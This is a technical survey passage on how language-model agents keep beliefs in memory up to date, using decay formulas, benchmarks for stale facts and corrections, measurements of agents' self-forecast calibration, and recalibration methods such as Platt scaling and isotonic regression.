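These questions have no agreed answers, so a shift in opinion can't be scored as better or worse calibrated, and changing one's mind after a good argument may be reasonable. The experiment also measured opinions right after the model had read the material, with all of it still in the prompt, whereas an agent looking up a customer might retrieve only five short entries. The experiment is more like the middle of a long task, where an agent might read "probably at Elm Street" as doubtful at the start and as settled after fifty messages written as if the address were certain. Kwon's tests can't rule this out, because they gave each hedge to an agent with almost nothing else in its prompt.

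## Benchmarks of stored beliefs that have gone out of date

A hedge can only record doubt that somebody had when the agent wrote the entry. Suppose a customer says without hesitation that she lives at 14 Elm Street, and the agent stores the address correctly. If she moves in September, the entry becomes false, but its wording and source stay the same. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests this problem in agents that inherit old notes. The agent's note comes from a record of day 31, and in one version of the test a newer record replaces that one on day 68. When the agent decides what to do on day 79, the note looks identical in both versions. To doubt such an entry sensibly, an agent has to consider how old it is and how quickly facts of that kind change.

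### How quickly facts expire

A birthplace never changes, but a home address changes every few years, at a time the shop can't predict. The on-call engineer, who answers alarms outside office hours, changes on a known schedule, such as every Monday at nine.

The simplest model for the address assumes a constant rate of change $\lambda$, so that a customer is as likely to move next month whether she arrived last week or ten years ago. The probability that the address is still right after time $t$ is then

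$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies it to how long agents can work on a task before they fail. The half-life is $\ln 2 / \lambda$. If 2% of customers move each month, $\lambda$ is about 0.02 per month and half the stored addresses are out of date after 34 months. A birthplace never changes, so $\lambda$ is zero and the age of the record is no reason to doubt it.

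The formula works poorly for an entry that names the on-call engineer. With an average stint of one week, it gives a probability of 0.65 that the entry is still right after three days and 0.32 after eight. But an entry written on Monday morning is almost certainly right for seven days and almost certainly wrong after that, so the system should store an end date instead of a rate.

Even for addresses the rate may not be constant. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, used a more general formula, the Weibull distribution:

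$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}},$$

where $\tau$ sets the typical lifetime. A shape $\kappa$ of 1 gives the constant rate, and a shape below 1 means that a fact becomes less likely to change the longer it has held. Karhade fitted the formula to facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. The shape was below 1 for every group of Wikipedia facts and for nine of the ten groups of patient facts. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which became more likely to change with time.

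Some of this pattern may come from pooling people with different rates. Suppose half of a shop's customers are students, 10% of whom move each month, and the other half are homeowners, 0.5% of whom move each month. The overall rate starts at 5.25% a month. Among customers still at the same address after a year, only 23% are students, so the rate has dropped to 2.7%, although no individual has become less likely to move. An agent that can tell students from homeowners should use a separate constant rate for each group, which is again a choice of reference class.

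Many designs ignore such differences. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, halves a fact's confidence score every 30 days by default. An address stored at 0.95 would fall to 0.24 after 60 days, although a 2% monthly moving rate justifies 0.91. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets a rate for each category, with half-lives from 19 days for facts about identity and relationships to 4 days for logistics. Even a fact about someone's identity keeps only 0.2% of its weight after six months. Such a weight might help to rank memories, but it is a poor estimate of the probability that the fact is true. In Karhade's experiments, a single decay rate for all facts did 18 times worse than ignoring age, and using separate rates for different kinds of fact recovered the lost performance.

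### Two rules for ageing beliefs

Nous and BeliefMem, the two memory systems that store probabilities, treat age in opposite ways. Nous changes the probability itself. If nothing has updated an attribute for a time $\Delta t$, Singh mixes its distribution with one that gives all $n$ listed values the same probability:

$$p_t(v) = r^{\Delta t}\,p_0(v) + \bigl(1 - r^{\Delta t}\bigr)\frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $r$ is a retention factor that can differ between attributes. With two addresses on the list and a daily retention of 0.99, $r^{60}$ is about 0.55, so the probability of Elm Street falls from 0.95 to about 0.75 after 60 days without news.

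The rule is right to lower confidence in the old address, but it reassigns the lost probability arbitrarily. As Elm Street falls to 0.75, Oak Avenue rises from 0.05 to 0.25, although nobody has mentioned it. If the customer has moved, she most likely lives at an address the shop has no record of. Nous can list "unknown" as a value, but the rule gives it no more than an equal share. The result also depends on how many values are listed. With five addresses, Elm Street would fall to 0.61 in the same 60 days.

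With two values, moreover, Nous can never let a belief that starts above 0.5 fall below it. Yet some beliefs should become more likely false than true as they age. *ERRAND* (2026), a design for agents that recheck their notes, allows for this. It gives each fact one rate $\lambda$ for leaving its recorded value and another, $\mu$, for returning to it. Without observation, the probability $q$ that the entry is out of date follows

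$$q(t+\Delta) = q^{\infty} + \bigl(q(t) - q^{\infty}\bigr)e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q^{\infty} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

Suppose an agent has stored the entry "API X is down". If outages end at a rate of 0.5 per day and new ones start at 0.02 per day, $q^{\infty}$ is 0.96. Three days after a confirmed outage, the probability that the entry is out of date is about 0.76. An agent that used this rule would have a reason to try API X again, even without any news. However, someone has to estimate two realistic rates for each fact before the rule can be used.

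BeliefMem ranks entries lower in retrieval the longer they go without an update, but it doesn't change their probabilities. According to *Belief Memory*, it multiplies an entry's similarity to the current request by $\lambda^{\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is now a fixed decay factor and $\tau$ counts the steps since the last update. If the shop's agent looks up the customer's address and Elm Street is the only one on file, that entry will probably still come first, and the agent will retrieve the same 0.95 as on the day it was stored.

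The rule can also hide facts that are still true. With a decay factor of 0.99, a birthplace stored 300 steps ago keeps 5% of its score and can rank below a barely relevant note from this morning. Because BeliefMem measures age in steps, a stored address can lose more of its score in a busy afternoon than in a quiet month.

Neither system's results show how well its rule works on stale beliefs. Singh reports that the Nous rule was never triggered during the LoCoMo evaluation and says that testing it would require a benchmark that deliberately asks about outdated facts.

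### Corrections that don't reach the agent

An agent may act on an out-of-date entry for three reasons. A correction may exist but never reach its prompt. The agent may use the old value even though the correction is in its prompt. Or there may be no correction, so the entry's age is the only reason to doubt it. If a benchmark combines all three into one score, a developer can't tell whether to improve the search, the model or the way the agent accounts for age.

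*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* focuses on the case where the agent isn't automatically shown the correction. The newer record is in an archive, and the agent sees it only if it uses one of a limited number of checks on the right note.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a memory system doesn't act on signs that an entry has expired. A simulated agent picks a tool for each task and remembers which tools worked. The test has four phases of 40 tasks, and in the third the hidden rules reverse, so the remembered tools fail. In that phase, the agent solved 30.9% of the tasks without memory, 21.0% with append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, and 95.0% with TEPA, which withdraws contradicted entries. A version that ran real software on real files gave nearly the same figures (29.8%, 20.3% and 95.0%).

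A fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools in these runs, so the scores compare rules for managing memory and don't measure how a model treats old notes. The result still shows that having a memory can be worse than having none.

A memory that replaced old entries with new ones also scored 21.0%. It stored only successes, so when the old tool failed, the memory didn't change and the program picked the same tool again. An agent that wrongly believes a tool works can find out by using it, but only if its memory records failures.

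TEPA does count them. It estimates an entry's reliability from its successes $s$ and failures $f$ as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

and withdraws the entry if $q$ drops below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own this would be slow, because an entry with ten successes would need 25 failures. A second rule therefore withdraws an entry when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes to judge by. Changing the 0.3 threshold made little difference in the experiments, whereas a longer window for "recent" outcomes slowed the system noticeably.

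TEPA's advantage depends on the kind of correction. In a MemoryAgentBench test with the model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where new facts arrived as plain statements, TEPA and simple overwriting both answered 89.0% of questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. In a simulated stream of changing user preferences, the most careful version of TEPA did no better overall than having no memory.

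TEPA also has to recognise when two pieces of evidence concern the same thing, which it does by matching keys, such as a customer's name plus "shipping address". When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success in the reversal phase fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. The link may be harder to find in ordinary conversation, because a customer who mentions a broken leg gives the system no key that matches "cycles to work".

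### Corrections that the agent has but doesn't use

Giving a model the relevant memories directly is one way to separate failures to find them from failures to use them. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) does this for conflicts that the evidence can't settle, and compares the results with those of a full memory system.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 74 questions about updated facts. They gave the models four numbered statements with each question and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old value.

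Age may not be the only cause of these errors. The test's "current" facts are invented and often contradict what the models learned in training. In one, Thomas Kyd has replaced Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its weights rather than on the older note. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names. Models might do better with facts they didn't learn in training, such as a customer's address.

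In those questions, one statement openly contradicts another. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, made the conflict implicit. A user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asks three questions about each:

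- a direct one, such as whether the user still commutes by bike;
- one with a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for this week.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute, such as city of residence. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the leg and the commute. The table gives the percentage of responses that a grading model accepted.

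| Scenario and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, direct question | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Same attribute, false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same attribute, ordinary request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Carried over, direct question | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Carried over, false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
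| Carried over, ordinary request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Average of all six | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested without a memory system in May 2026, had both remarks in its prompt for every question. It correctly answered 92% of the direct questions about a single attribute, but only 30% of the questions with a false premise about the same histories. In most of these failures, then, the model could find the change in all that text when asked about it, but accepted the old belief when the user assumed it. A shop's agent might recognise that a customer has moved if asked, but still use her old address when she says "send it to my usual address".

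LightMem, a memory system running on the older GPT-4o-mini, often failed even when its search succeeded. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Even with that evidence, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the false-premise questions. When new evidence arrived, the system usually looked up the old entry, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

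Chao and colleagues' CUPMem makes that decision when it stores new evidence. It searches for beliefs that the change might affect and marks each one active, stale or unresolved. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 68.0%, against 8.7% for the same model with the history in its prompt. Most of its gain over Gemini came from requests with false premises. It did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so marking an entry as stale didn't ensure that the agent made a suitable plan.

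Every scenario contains a belief that the answer key treats as invalid, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a system gives up beliefs that still hold. In some cases, it would be more reasonable to doubt the old belief than to reject it. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a bark scorpion in his boot and relentless dry heat. He may have moved to the desert or be there on holiday. A calibrated agent would become less confident that he lives in Portland and perhaps ask him.

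*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) includes cases in which nothing has changed. It follows simulated users' opinions on health, politics, personal values and products through 2,400 series of 10 to 50 conversations. After each conversation, a model estimates the user's position on scales from −1 to +1. Sometimes the user has met new evidence and changed position, and sometimes the conversation contains only pressure.

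The test covered seven models, all now old. Giving them five earlier conversations as well as the current one raised their accuracy in following real changes by an average of 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o did best, rising from 0.71 to 0.83. A second score is the rate at which a model changes its estimate when given evidence, minus the rate at which it does so without evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42, so both responded more to evidence than to pressure.

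Myakala and colleagues also conclude that models that are good at following real changes are bad at resisting false ones, but the evidence is weak. Their resistance score is 1 minus the similarity between the change the model predicts and the user's true change. If the user hasn't changed, the formula as printed gives a perfect 1 whatever the model predicts. The published scores range from 0.57 to 0.81, so either the users did change in those conversations or the calculation differed from the formula. The models also only read finished transcripts, so the test can't show whether they would persuade a real user to change their opinion.

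### Old entries without any correction

Each of these tests includes an event that could alert the agent to the change. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) distinguishes a further case, in which information becomes invalid only because its time has run out, and no message replaces or corrects it. Kwon's agents likewise saw no correction when Alice's promotion was reversed, because the memory system never received the conversation in which someone mentioned the reversal.

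*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) tests expiry separately from other kinds of change. Of its 530 questions, 120 are about facts that were true for a limited period that has ended. As in the on-call engineer example, an agent can compare the end of that period with today's date and be certain that the entry has expired. Other questions are about values that a later statement replaced, or that changed and then changed back.

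A stored address has no set date on which it stops being true. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) comes closer to testing beliefs of this kind. It includes a category of facts about changing states of the world, which the agent should choose to verify before reusing. The benchmark scores this choice but doesn't carry out the check, so an agent could score well by verifying everything that might change, whether the chance that it has changed is 2% or 60%.

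Testing whether an agent has the right degree of doubt would require many entries of known age that someone has checked for current accuracy. Suppose an agent assigns a confidence of 0.75 to each of 400 sixty-day-old addresses, as the Nous rule might, and 365 (about 91%) turn out to be right. The agent doubts them too much, though no single address could have revealed the mistake. The addresses would have to belong to real customers, because in an invented world the benchmark's designers decide how often people move, and an agent that learned that rate would still have the wrong rate for the shop.

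## Measurements of agents' confidence against their accuracy

Hardly anyone has checked enough real stored entries to test an agent's confidence in them. Researchers have instead mostly measured confidence in things that are easier to grade. Lin and colleagues tested agents' forecasts of whole tasks and their confidence in single steps. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) tracked how reliable other models' answers are, and *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated whether an agent's next action would help. These studies show how well current methods work when outcomes are available, which is an easier problem than judging stored entries.

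### What each method can detect

Suppose the shop's agent has the entry "Customer's shipping address is 14 Elm Street", and the customer has moved.

The simplest way to get a confidence value is to ask the model for one, which works with any model and adds about one line of output. The replies tend to be high, round numbers, and they depend on how the question is phrased. According to Lin and colleagues, they can also shift towards what the user seems to want. In the Elm Street case, even an answer without these faults wouldn't help much, because the model has only an unqualified statement to base it on.

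Another method is to generate the answer several times and count how often the results agree. A common version, called semantic entropy, first groups the samples by meaning, so that "14 Elm Street" and "Elm Street, number 14" count as the same answer. Grouping is harder for actions, because two differently written database queries may return the same result, and the same query may return different results an hour later. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since ten samples at each step of a fifty-step task means 500 generations. Repeating a whole task may be impossible if it involves sending a message or deleting a file.

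Agreement between samples is useful when a wrong answer comes from chance variation in the model's output. It gives no information about an error that is already in the prompt. Let $m$ be the text of the entry, $Y$ its truth and $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ the sampled answers. If the model has no other information about the customer, the samples depend on the text and not on where she lives:

$$\Pr(y_{1:k} \mid m, Y{=}1) = \Pr(y_{1:k} \mid m, Y{=}0).$$

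As in the API X example, evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't change the probability of the entry.

If ten independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time about which of two addresses is current, all name the same address, their agreement multiplies the odds for that address by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or nearly 4,800. Ten matching samples from a model that reads the same note each time leave the odds unchanged. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in groups of agents, where one early, confident mistake can spread and produce a unanimous vote.

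Token probabilities have this weakness too, as does a variant in which a developer shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to the word "True". A developer with access to the model's internal activity can use a small classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of error. A probe may detect uncertainty about an answer the model has stated firmly, but it can't detect that the customer has moved, because the move changed nothing inside the model.

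A separate critic, usually a second language model that rates the first one's answer or action, can do better if it gets different evidence. A critic that reads only the Elm Street entry will probably approve it. If it also gets the entry's date and the original message with the words "for now", it has a reason to give a lower rating.

These limits are less strict when the model has other relevant knowledge. If an entry places Paris in Germany, the model's training will conflict with it, and the samples may disagree. Sampling could also help earlier, when the system writes its entries. The system could extract facts from the same conversation five times and compare the results, which might show that "for now" appears in two of the five versions. That would catch some writing mistakes, but it would not detect a later move.

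Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't determine what an agent should do about its doubt. Lin and colleagues sort methods by the source of the uncertainty, the way a method estimates or uses it, and the stage of the agent's work where it applies. The right response depends on the source. If a customer writes "send it to the usual place" and the agent is 60% confident it has the right address, it should ask what she means if she has two usual places, and check the address if she has one that may be old. Among the papers Lin and colleagues classified, seven applied repeated sampling to memory and only one applied stated confidence, though some of the seven may treat memory only as part of a retrieval system.

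### Agents forecasting their own success

Lin and colleagues also had agents forecast their own success as they worked. At every step, the agent stated the probability that its current action was right and the probability that it would complete the task. The benchmark determined the outcome automatically, so the forecasts could be compared with it.

In HotpotQA, the agent answered 300 questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with at most six steps to search and reply for each. In ALFWorld, the household text game, it had up to 50 steps. The table shows results for the agent's forecasts of success on the whole task. The pooled error is the ECE of the forecasts from all steps, so a run of six steps contributes six forecasts with the same outcome. The gaps are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

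| Model and task | Tasks completed | Pooled error | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in a task. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, barely lowered its forecast as its success rate dropped. Adding its gaps back to the success rates gives an average forecast of 0.49 at the first step and 0.45 at the sixth, while the success rate fell from 66% for all 300 runs to 13% for the 15 runs that reached step six.

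Lin and colleagues made that adjustment with a formula that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, it separated successful from failed runs far better than the agents' own forecasts did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. An AUROC below 0.5 means that Llama's higher forecasts tended to come from runs that failed. One likely reason is that Llama's average forecast rose from roughly 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, and only slow runs, most of which failed, reached those last steps.

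The step-count rule did less well on HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps. It was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts (0.046 against 0.125) and slightly worse at ranking runs, but neither difference was reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs clearly better than the step count did, which was no better than chance for Gemini.

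Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Lin and colleagues ran in August 2026, is the only commercial model in these experiments. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but had twice the calibration error, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Its late gap is based on only 13 forecasts, far fewer than its early gap. Such figures are useful because developers seldom publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports they examined.

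The success of the step count suggests a similar test for stored beliefs, comparing the model's stated confidence with a rule that uses only the entry's age and kind. If the rule does better, asking the model adds little. These experiments didn't involve stored entries, so they can't show which does better.

#### Single steps and whole tasks

An agent can be overconfident that it will complete a task while being underconfident in the individual steps. In ALFWorld, both open models were on average underconfident in their actions at every stage, but late in the game their forecasts of completing the task were far too high. Lin and colleagues compare this with work by Xuan and colleagues, who found that an agent's confidence in whether to call a tool and its confidence in the final answer can be wrong in opposite directions. A developer who has measured the bias in one kind of confidence therefore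 can't assume that the same agent's other kinds share it.

Lin and colleagues used the game's built-in planner to find each run's first mistake, meaning the first step that took the agent further from its goal. Qwen3.5-9B was on average 86% confident in that step and Llama 84%. This was about Llama's usual level, so a person watching the number would have had little warning. In six out of ten such runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in only 10% of them with Qwen and 8% with Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps the agent spent undoing the mistake.

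Forecasting an agent's success on a task by multiplying its confidence in each step makes overconfidence worse. If an agent needs four independent entries and has 0.9 confidence in each, but such entries are right only 75% of the time, it will put the chance that all four are right at $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The actual chance is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect on chains of four quiz or arithmetic questions, where calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain.

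Multiplying the confidence of each step can give the wrong probability of success for the whole task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues describe two steps that both depend on the same fair coin flip. Each has a 50% chance of success, so the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds.

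### Reliability learned from past outcomes

A system can record how often a model has been right instead of asking the model how sure it is. BaRe-Mem does this for a central model that can consult six adviser models. For each question, the central model produces its own answer and receives one from each adviser. BaRe-Mem estimates how likely each of the seven answers is to be correct, based on which model gave it and on the central model's internal representation of the question and the answer. The same adviser can therefore get a high estimate for arithmetic and a low one for general knowledge. BaRe-Mem updates its estimates when the correct answer becomes known.

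Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B alone and with advisers, replacing a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder set of tasks, the model scored 66.5% alone.

| Share of advisers' answers replaced | Advisers, no reliability record | Advisers with BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
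| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The record helped the model use good advice and ignore bad advice. At 100%, most of the protection came from the option not to consult, since a version that kept the reliability estimates but always consulted scored 54.7%.

The estimates moved in the right direction but stopped too early. When Feng and colleagues replaced all the answers, the advisers' accuracy was close to zero, and the central models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, still gave them about 0.2. The cause lies in the formula. BaRe-Mem records a correct answer as $+1$ and a wrong one as $-1$, predicts this score with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$, and converts the prediction into a probability by

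$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 1 under the root stands for random noise that the formula assumes in every outcome. More evidence makes $v$ shrink towards zero, but the 1 stays. For an adviser that is always wrong on similar questions, $\mu$ approaches $-1$ and $p$ approaches $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$.

Feng and colleagues offer this limit as an illustration, and the same reasoning applies at other levels of accuracy. If an adviser is right a fraction $a$ of the time on similar questions, $\mu$ settles near $2a - 1$. An adviser that is right 75% of the time would get an estimate of $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$, and one that is always right would get $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. The formula pulls every estimate towards 0.5. In this simplified case, the system could avoid this by using $(1+\mu)/2$, which approaches $a$.

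BaRe-Mem could perform well despite this because its choices depend on which option has the higher estimate, and the compression doesn't change how the advisers rank. Feng and colleagues show that if the ranking is right, choosing by rank alone does at least as well as the better of always consulting and never consulting. But the compression does matter when a decision depends on an absolute threshold. If a shop required 95% confidence before sending an expensive parcel, a source whose estimate can't rise above 0.84 would never qualify, however good its record.

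BaRe-Mem also estimates how likely the central model is to answer a question correctly on its own, using a record of past successes and failures and the model's internal representation of the question. This estimate is a form of self-doubt about answers. The model's accuracy rose steadily with the estimate, which therefore helped to identify questions the model was likely to get wrong.

#### A critic with a record of earlier runs

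Critic Experience Bank applies a similar idea to actions. Before the agent acts, a critic model estimates the probability that the action will bring the task closer to completion. After the run, a language model reviews it and labels each action productive or unproductive. The system stores the label with the action, the situation, the feedback that followed and the critic's original confidence. When the agent proposes a new action, the critic receives similar past cases, both productive and unproductive. For example, it might see that clicking "Continue" before filling in the postcode cleared the form in an earlier run.

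Zeng and colleagues tested the method with three critic models on four benchmarks covering web browsing, phone apps and command-line work. Its ECE, Brier score and AUROC were the best or tied for best in all twelve combinations. It reduced ECE by up to 53.8% compared with the strongest other training-free method. This is a relative reduction, so an ECE of 0.20 would fall to about 0.09.

Rules determined the correct labels for the evaluation, but in use the system learns from labels that a model assigns afterwards. This is better than asking the model to grade its beliefs with no new information, because the labelling model is shown what happened after each action. The labels can still be misleading. If the agent enters an old address, 14 Elm Street, in the order form and the shop's software replies "Order confirmed", the labelling model will probably mark the action as productive. The next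 time the agent is about to use an old address, the critic will be given a case in which doing so appeared to work. The parcel's return two weeks later won't affect the label unless the system connects the two events.

### Correcting confidence with past cases

If a record shows that the beliefs an agent gives 0.9 confidence are right only 80% of the time, a developer can correct the confidence scores without changing the agent. A shop could make such a record by checking 80 stored addresses and comparing the results with the confidence its agent had given each one.

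| Agent's confidence | Checked | Correct | Share correct | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to these cases. One common form takes the log-odds of the confidence $c$, multiplies them by a number $\alpha$, and adds a number $\beta$:

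$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta.$$

The best fit to the 80 addresses is $\alpha \approx 0.42$ and $\beta \approx 0.45$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the corrected confidence levels lie closer together than the originals. The curve also gives corrected values for confidence levels the agent hasn't used yet, such as 0.75.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher confidence should never get a lower corrected value. In the example, entries at 0.7 were correct more often than entries at 0.8, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint rate, 22 out of 30. It can fit a curve of any rising shape, but it needs more data, because chance can easily cause a reversal like this one in groups of ten and twenty.

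Both methods improve calibration but do little to improve discrimination. Platt scaling with a positive $\alpha$ preserves the ranking of the entries. Isotonic regression can change the ranking only by merging neighbouring levels, and an address at 0.8 now ranks the same as one at 0.7.

Lin and colleagues' results for Llama show that a correction can mislead when discrimination is not checked. Isotonic regression reduced the pooled calibration error of Llama's forecasts from 0.650 to less than 0.001 by giving practically every forecast the same value, about 0.11, the share of forecasts that came from successful runs. Llama's higher forecasts went with failure, and isotonic regression could not use that pattern because it only fits curves that never fall. Platt scaling might have fitted a negative $\alpha$ and reversed the ranking, for an AUROC of about 0.71. But that would still be worse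 than counting steps, and it would be risky to rely on an agent continuing to be wrong in the same way.

A single correction can also leave errors that depend on something other than confidence. On HotpotQA, isotonic regression cut Qwen2.5-32B's pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028. It reduced underconfidence at early steps but left overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged, because it corrects a forecast of 0.5 the same way at step one and step six. Applying one curve to stored addresses from yesterday and from two years ago would be a similar mistake in a memory.

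Correcting the forecasts with 25 graded runs improved their calibration in about three quarters of Lin and colleagues' repeated trials, and using 200 improved it in nearly all of them. The additional runs didn't improve the ranking.

### Why stored beliefs are harder to calibrate

Wang and colleagues could correct the confidence attached to stored claims because they used simulated assistant tasks, whose designers know the truth. A shop would have to find out the truth itself, and it would face several difficulties that the experiments above mostly avoided.

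#### Few entries are ever checked

Estimating a success rate near 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 independent checks. A team that wants separate estimates for four levels of agent confidence and three kinds of fact needs about 3,000. If the team has 10,000 entries and learns the truth about 1% of them, it has 100 checks, or about eight per group, and each estimate has a margin of error of more than 25 points.

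Platt scaling needs fewer checks because it estimates only two numbers, but it gives poor results if the true curve has a different shape from the one it assumes. A system may also rank sources well long before it can calibrate them. BaRe-Mem improved clearly with feedback on about 170 questions, less than 1% of the total. However, Feng and colleagues decided how much feedback the system got, and each question could provide outcomes for all six advisers.

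#### The checked entries aren't a random sample

A shop is more likely to check an address before it sends an expensive order. Suppose the shop's agent is equally confident in each of 1,000 stored addresses. Of these, 200 belong to customers with expensive orders, and 180 of those are right. Of the other 800, 640 are right, so 82% of all the addresses are right. If the shop checks half of the first group and 5% of the second, it will on average find that 90 of 100 and 32 of 40 are right, or 87% of the addresses it checks.

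The shop can correct this if it knows how likely it was to check each entry. Each check in the first group represents two addresses and each check in the second represents twenty, so the estimate becomes

$$\frac{90 \times 2 + 32 \times 20}{1000} = 0.82.$$

Weighting works only if every entry had some chance of being checked. If an agent obeys every warning like "API X failed", it never tests those warnings, and no weighting can recover their accuracy. The theory of recalibration depends on the assumption that feedback is not biased in this way.

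One of Feng and colleagues' experiments had a similar bias. A lead model used BaRe-Mem to assign parts of a task to workers, and the system learned only about workers that the lead model had tried, so an unlucky start could have left a good worker low in the ranking with few chances to move up. The system still completed more tasks with BaRe-Mem than with a simple count of past successes. In some versions of the test, the lead model moved on to the next worker whenever it rejected an answer, which gave lower-ranked workers a chance. An agent that treats a stored belief as settled has no comparable reason to try an alternative.

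#### Related entries fail together

If an agent misreads one conversation, it may write five false entries about the same customer. Later it may summarise them into a sixth. A check on any of these says a lot about the others, so six checks provide much less information than six checks on unrelated entries. For groups of $m$ entries with a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, $n$ checks are worth about

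$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 checked entries from 20 conversations, five from each, and a correlation of 0.5, the shop effectively has 33 checks.

Lin and colleagues measured this kind of dependence between the steps of a run. If errors were independent, the average success rate at each step implies that Qwen3.5-9B would have completed the first 20 steps of a game without a mistake 49% of the time. It did so 62% of the time, so its errors were concentrated in fewer runs. In a memory, the same pattern would mean that most customers' records are more accurate than average and a few contain many errors. An average confidence of 0.9 can then be correct for the whole store but far too high for one of those few customers.

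Dependence between entries can also make a correction look more effective than it is. If a developer fits the curve on three entries from a conversation and tests it on the other two, the test entries aren't independent of those used for fitting. Lin and colleagues kept all forecasts from one run together when they fitted and tested their corrections. For memory, a developer would have to keep together all entries that share an origin, which requires knowing each entry's provenance.

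#### The model and the world change

A correction fitted to one model's confidence applies only to that model. On the same HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-32B's early forecasts were too low by about 0.10 and Gemini's were too high by about 0.25. A team that kept adding 0.10 to forecasts after switching from Qwen to Gemini would widen the gap to about 0.35. The old model's entries may also remain in the store for years alongside the new model's, so the system has to record which model assigned each confidence value.

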